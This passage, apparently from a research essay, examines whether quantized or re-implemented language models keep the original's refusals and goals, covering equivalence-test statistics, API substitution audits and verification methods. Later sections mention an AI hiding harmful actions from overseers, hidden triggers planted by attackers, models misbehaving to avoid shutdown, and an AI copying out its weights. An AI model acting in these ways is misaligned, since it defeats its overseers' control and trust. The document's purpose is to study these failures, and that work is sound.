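*n* = [1.96√0.10 + 0.84√(0.10 − 0.0004)]² / 0.0004 ≈ 1,960

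AdvBench, with 520 requests, is far too small for this.

To show equivalence within a tolerance *m*, when the true shift is zero, the tester needs

*n* = *c* × (1.645 + 1.28)² / *m*²

With 10% churn and a tolerance of 2 points, the test needs about 2,140 prompts. Singh's formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 and gives 1,546, which is too few for 80% power. An unchanged model would pass only about 60% of the time, because the interval can extend past the tolerance at either end. The table uses the formula with 1.28.

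| Churn | Tolerance of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 170 |
| 10% | 8,560 | 2,140 | 340 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 690 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of prompts needed. The test also needs more prompts when there is a true shift within the tolerance. If the true shift is 1 point and the tolerance is 2 points, the tester needs about 6,200 prompts at 10% churn.

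Opposite changes on different subjects can cancel out, so a careful tester would test each subject separately. With ten subjects and 2,140 prompts for each, a version whose behavior hasn't shifted has an 80% chance of passing each test but only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that 11% to about 80% takes roughly 3,900 prompts per subject, or 39,000 in total.

Very rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%, which is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a service handling a million such requests a day would fail about 1,000 times. The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use, so it doesn't cover behavior that only a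 rare input triggers.

### Testing a model through an API

Many people use a model only through an API, which sends their prompts to a provider's server and returns text. They can't inspect the weight file, so they have to judge from the replies whether the provider is running the model it advertises.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of the provider's replies with a sample from a trusted copy. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Then

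distance = (average match within the provider's replies) + (average match within the trusted replies) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

If pairs of replies match in 20 positions on average within each set but in only 17 between sets, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To check whether chance could explain a distance that large, the tester repeats the calculation many times with two sets of replies from the trusted copy.

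With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (changing word choices so that software can later recognize the text). It was much worse at distinguishing FP16 from full precision. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had released. One provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

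Later studies found the test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is roughly the rate that false alarms alone would produce. Differences between inference frameworks could also cause false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that takes one reply per prompt from the provider and ranks it among many from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

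Both tests can raise false alarms about honest providers, because providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) sets the alarm threshold high enough that many of these legitimate setups pass. With that threshold and 200 requests, neither of the earlier tests ever detected a provider that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model.

The paper's own method calculates how surprising each reply is under the claimed model. It then adjusts for a temperature fitted to the whole batch, since an honest provider's settings affect every reply, and counts the replies that still look unusual. This caught the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. But it never caught an older Qwen release from the developer's own platform when the requests used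 default settings. It also treats 8-bit serving as honest, so a pass doesn't rule out 8-bit rounding.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) detected complete substitutions among 16 models at high rates with 250 requests per audit, but changed settings could cause a false alarm. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which software tools a model chooses to call, because small prompt changes rarely affect that choice. It detected all 630 substitutions in its tests.

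These tests are meant to identify which model is running, which is different from measuring how it behaves. A test that ignores the provider's system prompt is fairer to honest providers, but it can miss changes the prompt makes to how often the model refuses. A test that detects every 4-bit build would reject even those that refuse exactly as often as the original. Passing only means that the test found no significant difference, which doesn't prove that there is none.

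### Checks published by model makers

Some developers offer a way for outside providers to test their servers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found that Kimi K2 performed differently across providers. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes Moonshot's first check, which replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Such a check can find faults that are easy to fix. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using Moonshot's check to debug Kimi K2, and the fixes included updated chat templates.

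Moonshot AI released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6. The first confirms that the server applies the correct decoding settings, because wrong settings had caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported, according to Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The other five cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, competition math, tool calls and programming. The math test requires very long replies, which expose cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

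None of the six checks measures refusals or other safety behavior. A provider could pass them all with a build that has lost many of its refusals, because output quality is a poor measure of safety. Adding a fixed list of harmful and harmless prompts, with the original's refusal rates on them, would take little work compared with the six checks.

### Checking each token against a reference

A tester with the original weights can check a reply token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on random sampling on a computer not being truly random. vLLM adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total, and anyone who knows the seed (the starting value) can generate the same numbers.

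Suppose "You" scores 18.3 and "Sorry" 18.2, and the seed adds 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. The totals are 18.7 and 19.1, so a correct engine should output "Sorry". If the provider's reply has "You", the tester records the difference between the totals, a gap of 0.4. If the tokens match, the gap is zero. The tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from setups known to be correct. Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process all the reply's tokens at once.

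More than 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model correctly. The method distinguished 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000. A version that compares compressed copies of the model's internal states detected 4-bit weights within two tokens. However, the provider has to record those states, and they don't show whether it chose its tokens properly.

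The method is less sensitive when correct setups differ from one another. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the differences between two types of GPU were large enough that the method missed a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1. The Hugging Face implementation differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit cache does, so Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face out of their main set of acceptable setups. Testers therefore have to decide which differences are harmless before they can use the method to detect the others.

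Outsiders can't use this method on proprietary models, because it requires the weights. It also requires the provider to share its sampling seeds, except under greedy decoding. A dishonest provider could run the right model only for requests that use greedy decoding. The method measures numerical agreement, so a 4-bit build fails whether or not it refuses fewer requests than the original. It is best used to find faults in a port that should match the original closely, before running slower tests of behavior.

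A system fingerprint is a weaker aid. Some providers attach this code to each reply to identify the current setup of their servers. Users can treat a new code as a reason to retest, but they can't learn from it how behavior has changed, and they have to trust the provider to update it.

### Can anyone prove equivalence?

A proof could cover every possible prompt, while tests cover only a sample. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, which allows more than 10¹⁰² different prompts of 20 tokens. That is too many to check one by one, so formal verification covers whole ranges of inputs at once by calculating limits that the program's output can never exceed for any input in the range.

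Rounding makes such limits very loose. Suppose a layer adds 4,096 products, each input is 1, and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.05. If the errors all had the same sign, the output could change by up to 205. With random signs, the typical change is about 1.8. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it can rule it out, and the limits grow over dozens of layers. They can easily become much wider than the margins between tokens, so they wouldn't show that any token stays the same.

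Most quantized builds can't be proven to give the same replies as the original, because tests have already found replies that differ. An engineer could try to prove something weaker, such as that the build never gives a harmful answer that the original would refuse, but "harmful" has no mathematical definition, so the proof would have to rely on a classifier that makes mistakes. Proof is more realistic for ports that should match bit for bit, because the engineer only has to show that two programs do the same operations in the same order.

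Zero-knowledge proofs solve a related problem by letting a provider show that it ran a particular computation correctly without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B and another that would need about 41 days for a 2,000-token reply from Llama 2 13B. Such a proof shows that the provider ran the agreed model, but if that model is a 4-bit build, the proof doesn't show whether the build behaves like the original.

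### Rules on retesting

The evidence supports testing each build against its original, as Kaya recommends for 4-bit builds. Changing the inference engine also justifies a new test, since it can change how often jailbreaks succeed.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to fully assess serious risks before releasing a model, and again under certain conditions. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and justify in their own safety frameworks. The code's examples include stages of development, user access and the amount of computing power used to run the model. A developer could make quantization or a new inference engine a trigger point, but neither is among the examples.

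Signatories also have to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks no longer work, for example because a model's capabilities or "propensities" have changed materially or its safeguards have become materially less effective. A 4-bit build that refused half as often as the original would probably require an early review, but the developer may not discover the change without first testing the build, which is a weakness of the rule.

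The code also leaves out most people who quantize models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that its safety rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A volunteer who publishes a 4-bit version of a small open model is unlikely to be covered.

The code allows the companies it covers to reuse earlier results in a new assessment if those results are "still appropriate". A company could reasonably reuse the original's refusal results for a build that had passed an equivalence test on the same kinds of prompts, but a similar score on a general benchmark would not be enough to justify this.

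## Whether matching behavior is enough to preserve goals

Passing an equivalence test on refusals does not show that a re-implementation shares the original model's goals. Whether it shares them depends partly on what counts as a goal.

Finnveden and colleagues say that an AI system has a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving it. It may make mistakes, but on average it must pursue the goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated person would. Its failures must also be accidental, not meant to undermine the institution it serves. By this definition, two versions of a model can make different mistakes and still have the same goal.

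The system's values also don't have to match its creators' exactly. A system that guards against weapons of mass destruction could treat some borderline cases differently than its creators would, as long as it stops every flagrant use and rarely interferes with normal life.

### Why a refusal rate is not a goal

Different goals can produce the same refusal rate. A model might refuse to help with a weapon because it aims to prevent harm, because it aims to please its testers, or because it has learned to react to certain words. In other situations, a model that aims to prevent harm might warn a user about a danger nobody had mentioned, while one that aims to please its testers might help with the weapon if it were sure nobody was checking. A model that only reacts to certain words would help once someone rephrased the request.

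Refusals can also stay the same while other behavior changes. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that refusals held up in quantized models while bias in their open-ended answers got worse as precision fell. The paper attributes this to behaviors with narrow margins flipping first. A fall in the refusal rate doesn't prove that a goal has changed either, because the damaged model may have become worse at detecting harmful requests.

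### Preferences and values in quantized models

Few studies have tested whether conversion changes anything closer to a goal. Masud and Shefa come closest in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026), which studies a preference they planted themselves. They told a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to prefer pandas, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained two other copies on those numbers. Both of these copies came to favor pandas, although the word never appeared in their training data, an effect called subliminal learning. They also trained two control models on numbers from a copy with no such instruction, and two more models on ordinary text that openly mentioned pandas.

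The table shows the probability that each model named the panda as its favorite animal, averaged over 50 versions of the question. HQQ is a quantization method that needs no sample text.

| Version | Controls (average) | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
| HQQ, 8-bit | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% |
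| NF4, 4-bit | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

Masud and Shefa measure the planted preference by subtracting the controls' probability from the trained model's. At 4 bits, HQQ raised this difference to about 1.3 times its original size and NF4 cut it to about 0.3 times, although the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only 4%. Shuffling HQQ's errors within each group of 64 weights produced preferences from 0.22 to 1.58 times the original. The pattern of the errors therefore matters as well as their size, as Kaya's experiments also showed for refusals.

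The preference that came from panda text barely changed in the table. It may be more robust because the training was explicit, but those models also reached the same strength of preference after 9 training steps instead of 342, so their weights had changed by a different amount. Masud and Shefa can't separate the two explanations. They also tested only one model and one harmless preference, and measured only the first word of the answer. Nobody checked whether the models would act to benefit pandas, so the result concerns a stated preference, not a goal in the sense used by Finnveden and colleagues.

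Other stated opinions mostly stay the same after 4-bit rounding. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave political questionnaires to eight open-weight models in 14 languages and at three levels of quantization. Quantization had no significant effect overall, but the wording of the prompt and the language could both change the results. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found consistent results for quantized and unquantized versions. In *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026), answers to personality questions stayed largely stable at 4 bits but became less consistent at 2 bits.

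On the test of moral choices in *UniComp* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.6 before compression and 98.4 after 4-bit quantization with either AWQ or GPTQ. Pruning half its weights with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern lowered the score to 79.8.

Averages like these can hide changes in both directions. Wu and Semenova (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models under 11 compression methods and found that the overall bias score could stay stable while bias shifted greatly in opposite directions for different groups of people. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that at 3 bits, 6% to 21% of questions that had shown no bias at full precision began to draw stereotyped answers. However, *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) found no increase in stereotypes in models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. The smallest model became less varied in what it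 said, and the two larger ones changed only in style, using more dashes.

There is much less evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) studies how often models abandon an answer when a user challenges it. Most of its multiple-choice tests used 4-bit models, so the researchers repeated one comparison with Qwen3-4B at full precision. Its first answers matched the 4-bit model's on 39 of 40 questions. The researchers were studying the difference in how often the model gave in between two placements in the test, which was 7.8 points at 4 bits and 11.1 at full precision. The repeat was only a check on that finding, and agreement on first answers is little evidence of how readily each version gives in.

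In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked quantized models to label statements true or false. Most 4-bit models did nearly as well as their originals, although Qwen2.5 14B fell from 91.8% to 73.7% on statements joined by "and" when quantized with AWQ. Telling a quantized model that it was a dishonest assistant often made it give false answers, even though its internal states still distinguished true statements from false ones. Because the model was lying on instruction, the test doesn't show whether quantization makes a model more likely to deceive people in pursuit of its own goals.

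All of these studies score replies to prompts. None tests how a converted model behaves while working toward a goal over many steps, which is the behavior that matters most for the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*.

### Goals as a matter of function

Functionalism is the philosophical view that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is the state that rain tends to cause and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. On this view, a goal is whatever state plays the right part in choosing actions, so a re-implementation with all the same dispositions as the original has the same goals, even if every weight is different.

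This view suits an institution well because an institution is concerned with what its systems do. It would have no reason to worry about a difference between two versions that could never affect their actions.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, apply similar reasoning to the idea of scanning a human brain and running it as software. They distinguish several kinds of success, including these four:

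- The software's activity is more like that of the original brain than of any other brain, and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills.
- It can fill the person's social role. In the limit, people who knew the person can't tell which of the two is answering them.
- It has conscious experiences of the same kind.
- It is a continuation of the same person.

An institution that wants to preserve a system's goals needs something like the first two. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that even filling the social role requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, so the institution wouldn't have to settle whether the system is conscious or survives as the same individual.

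They also distinguish simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from emulation, which reproduces the internal process that causes them. Suppose a system's state changes according to

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

where *x* is the state and *I* the input. A simulation gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs. A strict emulation also has the same rule *f*, though it may represent the states differently as long as they correspond one to one. By this definition a model with a rotated internal state is an emulation, apart from rounding. A new model that has merely learned to imitate the old one's replies is at best a simulation. The distinction matters because a shared internal process gives a reason to expect the same behavior on inputs that nobody has compared.

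Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the system's own noise. Language models are noisy too, since most services choose tokens at random, and in Kaya's study this randomness alone changed more verdicts than 8-bit rounding did. But the standard is too lenient if the errors mostly push behavior in one direction. If the original refuses 90% of a certain kind of request and a build refuses 87%, nobody could tell the difference from ordinary randomness on any single request, but the build would comply about 30,000 more times over a million such requests.

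The larger difficulty is that dispositions include what a system would do in situations it has never faced, and some of those are impossible to test. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. Testers who can't find the factors can't include them in a test, but a system shown the factors can check them with one multiplication. It could behave well until it sees them and badly afterward. Situations that unfold over many years pose a similar problem because they take too many resources to simulate.

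Rounding errors are very unlikely to create such a precise trigger. But the original model may already have one, or an attacker may have planted one. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the system whenever it receives a recognizably new kind of input, and using tools that examine its internal states for signs of its intentions.

Internal checks can also miss changes in a port's behavior. In the panda experiment, both 4-bit methods preserved more than 99% of the change that training had made to the weights, measured along its original direction. An internal direction linked to the training also survived largely intact under both HQQ and random noise. A test for that direction alone would have missed that HQQ strengthened the preference while the noise weakened it.

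### Many goals can fit the same behavior

Knowing exactly how a system behaves in one setting may not be enough to determine its goals. The clearest results on this come from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its actions. Researchers represent the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and they usually assume that the agent does whatever earns the most reward.

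Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a large set of reward functions can fit the same observed behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates three reasons:

- If every action earns the same reward, all behavior is equally good, so this trivial reward function fits anything.
- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best action unchanged.
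- Two truly different aims may happen to recommend the same actions in the situations observed.

The last of these is the most serious for AI systems. An assistant that values truth and one that values approval will both give true answers to a tester who knows the facts. Their answers differ only when someone would prefer to hear something false.

Watching the agent in more settings can remove most of the ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions lead to the same best behavior in every possible environment, including ones that add known rewards of their own, if and only if they differ by a constant. For example, suppose one agent values a true answer at 2 and a flattering one at 1, while another values them at 4 and 2. Both tell the truth. If someone adds a reward of 1.5 for flattery, the first agent compares 2 with 2.5 and flatters, while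 the second compares 4 with 3.5 and stays honest. Adding 10 to both of an agent's values, however, would never change its choice.

No tester can try every environment, but a few may be enough. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can reveal its reward function up to a constant, if the agent chooses partly at random but favors better actions. The proof assumes a known link between the agent's aims and its choices, which nobody has established for language models. Still, the result suggests that when comparing a port with its original, a few tests in which plausible goals conflict are more informative than many in which they agree.

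Sometimes the remaining ambiguity does no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding the true reward function is unnecessary if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome in a given application. This is less reassuring for an institution meant to last millions of years, because it can't know what its future applications will be.

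Machine learning has a related problem called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training process as underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data. The researchers trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Within each set, the models differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. They scored about the same on ordinary tests but diverged on stress tests of particular kinds of behavior.

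### How far this applies to a near-copy

Models that match on tests can still behave differently elsewhere, a problem called underspecification. This is a strong reason to distrust a newly trained model that matches an old one on tests, but a weaker reason to distrust a port, because a port starts from the original's finished weights.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 collections of training text, they took three models with 1 billion weights, each trained from a different seed. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. They sent the resulting 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 replies to each. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the two agreed on which prompts got past their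 refusals, using a correlation where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same trained model before safety training | 0.984 |
| The same starting weights, text and order of text, but separate training runs | 0.844 |
| The same collection of text, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Only the safety training | 0.779 |

Models derived from the same trained model had nearly the same weaknesses, while models trained separately on the same text differed almost as much as models trained on different text. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs derived from the same trained model, but in only 27% of pairs trained from different seeds.

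The 0.844 comes from repeating one training run on other machines. The new runs started with the same weights and read the same text in the same order, but ended up only slightly more like the original than a run from a new seed. In training, each small numerical difference affects the next update to the weights, so the differences can grow, whereas a finished model's weights stay fixed when it writes a reply. If an archive kept the training data and code but lost the weights, retraining probably wouldn't recover the same model.

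*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained from different seeds came to agree faster and more reliably on common tokens than on rare ones. Matching behavior on everyday text is therefore especially weak evidence that two such models agree on unusual cases.

There is also reason to trust a port's test results more than those of a model trained or selected for good performance on particular examples, since such a model can do well on those examples without behaving well elsewhere. Ordinary rounding doesn't depend on which prompts a tester will later choose, so if a port passes on a random sample of prompts, its errors are not especially likely to be worse on other prompts of the same kind. This advantage disappears if an engineer makes 50 builds and keeps the one that passes.

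Ports can still diverge on unfamiliar inputs, as the 4-bit version of the small model Laya did. Tendencies added late and with little training may also be easier to lose, as with unlearning and perhaps the panda preference. Some conversions also involve a lot of new training, which brings them closer than an 8-bit build to the situation D'Amour and colleagues describe. Examples are a model that lost a quarter of its layers and was then trained on new examples, and one with newly trained vectors for 80,000 added tokens.

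### Exact identity as the prudent standard

A cautious institution could avoid these arguments by insisting on an exact copy. Comparing two checksums is quick and requires no judge, list of prompts, agreed tolerance, or theory of what goals are or where in the weights they sit. Two systems that perform exactly the same computation agree on every input, including inputs that nobody can test. Since nobody knows which digits of which weights matter to a model's goals, keeping all of them is a sensible precaution.

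The quick check verifies only the model's file. Reproducing the same computation would also require identical software and arithmetic, or a slow emulator, so the institution would still do most of its work on a faster port. It would then have to judge that port by its behavior.

The weights file may not contain everything that shapes what a long-running system does. *Model weight preservation*, an essay about keeping the weights of retired AI models, notes that what a current model picks up in conversation is stored in temporary internal states or separate memory, not in its weights. The essay treats this as a minor exception, but it could matter more for an agent that relies on years of stored notes. Whoever archives such an agent would have to decide which notes to keep.

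Exact copying also can't prevent the drift that Finnveden and colleagues fear when a system learns new facts. Most goals refer to other concepts, such as "democracy" or "harm", and learning can change how a system understands those concepts. This could happen even if a future system kept its goals in a separate file and the institution protected that file.

An exact copy of the whole computation preserves a fixed system's dispositions, but exactness isn't necessary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file's checksum but not what the model does. An exact copy also preserves every fault in the original, including any hidden trigger.

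### How close is close enough

How much error an institution can tolerate depends first on the stakes. If a system makes a billion decisions a year and a port introduces one new mistake per million, that adds 1,000 mistakes a year. That many misfiled documents might go unnoticed, but the port would be unacceptable if each mistake let someone build a biological weapon.

Correction can change this calculation. If a second system catches 99% of the mistakes in time, only 10 of the 1,000 remain. Agents can often correct their own mistakes too, but if an agent's goal has changed, its corrections will serve the new goal. An occasional wrong token therefore probably matters less to a system's goals than a small but steady change in what it treats as success.

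Random errors are easier to correct than errors that lean one way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having many systems judge a question and taking the majority view, the same method they suggest for correcting stored bits. But five copies of the same build, given the same prompt under greedy decoding, will normally all make the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore give the judges slightly different backgrounds. An institution could also use ports made by different methods, whose rounding errors are only weakly related. The vote would still not remove a bias that all the ports shared.

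The most dangerous errors are those that lead a system to work against its overseers. Errors in a port made in good faith are accidental, but they could still lead to deliberate harm. If rounding weakened a capable agent's commitment to its institution, the agent might choose harmful actions and hide them. It would no longer meet the definition of sharing the institution's goals, and a check that catches 99% of random mistakes might catch far fewer of its actions. An attacker can also deliberately prepare a model to misbehave after quantization.

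These considerations favor different standards for different jobs. A quantized build that passes a careful equivalence test may be good enough for drafting letters, because people can see and fix its mistakes. A system that controls weapons or approves its own successors warrants an exact reference copy, even if that takes a great deal of computing time.

### Reloading the original to check its successors

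An archived original can serve both as a backup and as a reference for checking later models. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an institution that gives an AGI the task of enforcing a constitution. As later AGIs learn and change, the institution reloads the original from its stored weights to check that they still hold to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and letting them decide what the US Constitution means.

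Finnveden and colleagues describe how such a judge might work. The institution starts a fresh copy, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know to decide the case. Because even a summary can influence the verdict, several copies receive the evidence and arguments in different orders and then discuss the case. If their verdicts depend on the order, or if a less-informed copy strongly rejects what a better-informed one proposes, the institution can treat this as a sign of possible drift and choose a safe option, even if it isn't the best one.

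Using the original model to check other systems suits slow, exact emulation. An institution may need the original's answers only on important or disputed questions, so it might not matter if each one took days. If the institution instead ports the original to a new engine, it has to trust the port before it can use the model to check anything. If the system under review runs on the same engine, one fault could affect both models and leave them in agreement.

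Even a perfect copy would leave some questions open. A judge from the distant past would have to learn a lot about the world before it could understand a new dilemma, and that learning might change its values. People reading the same constitution can also disagree about it, as Madison and Hamilton did over whether the US Constitution allowed a national bank.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly starting and resetting a mind would also raise severe ethical problems if it could suffer. They note that what harms an AI system might differ greatly from what harms a person.

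### What preserving retired models achieves

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models and to interview the models about their development and use. Its reasons include the models' possible welfare and the risk that a model will misbehave to avoid being shut down. The essay *Model weight preservation* supports the promise mainly as a precedent. It quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that developers should establish a record of cooperation because future models will know how people treated earlier ones.

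The essay expresses much more doubt that stored weights let anyone survive, and compares them to DNA. If scientists used a dead person's DNA to create new people with good lives, the dead person would not live again, and those good lives would not make up for any wrongs that person had suffered. Unlike DNA, weights encode a model's psychology, but the essay argues that this isn't enough for survival. If a distant galaxy happened to contain someone with your genes and your psychology, that person's survival would not be yours.

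Following the philosopher David Chalmers, the essay also distinguishes three things that might survive: the model as an abstract thing, a copy running on particular hardware, and a single conversation, which may pass through several machines. Keeping one file preserves neither the running copies nor the conversations. Keeping every piece of hardware might preserve the running copies but would cost far too much. According to the essay, copying the weights to another machine might count as a kind of survival on some theories of identity, but one stored file would continue only one of many lines of copies.

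Stored weights could preserve a model's goals even if these arguments about survival are right. A person who wants to protect a forest can be satisfied that someone else will protect it after they die. Similarly, an institution could find that a reloaded model pursues the right goals even if no individual has survived. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same kind of distinction between filling a person's role and being that person. However, a model that cares about its own continued existence might not accept a successor as a substitute, even one with the same goals.

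Keeping weights can also be dangerous. The essay quotes Olle Häggström, who imagines Anthropic discovering that a deployed model has extremely dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. If the company kept the weights after shutting the model down, an outsider could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out. Häggström argues that keeping them might then be unacceptably reckless. The essay concludes that developers should attach conditions to any promise to preserve weights.
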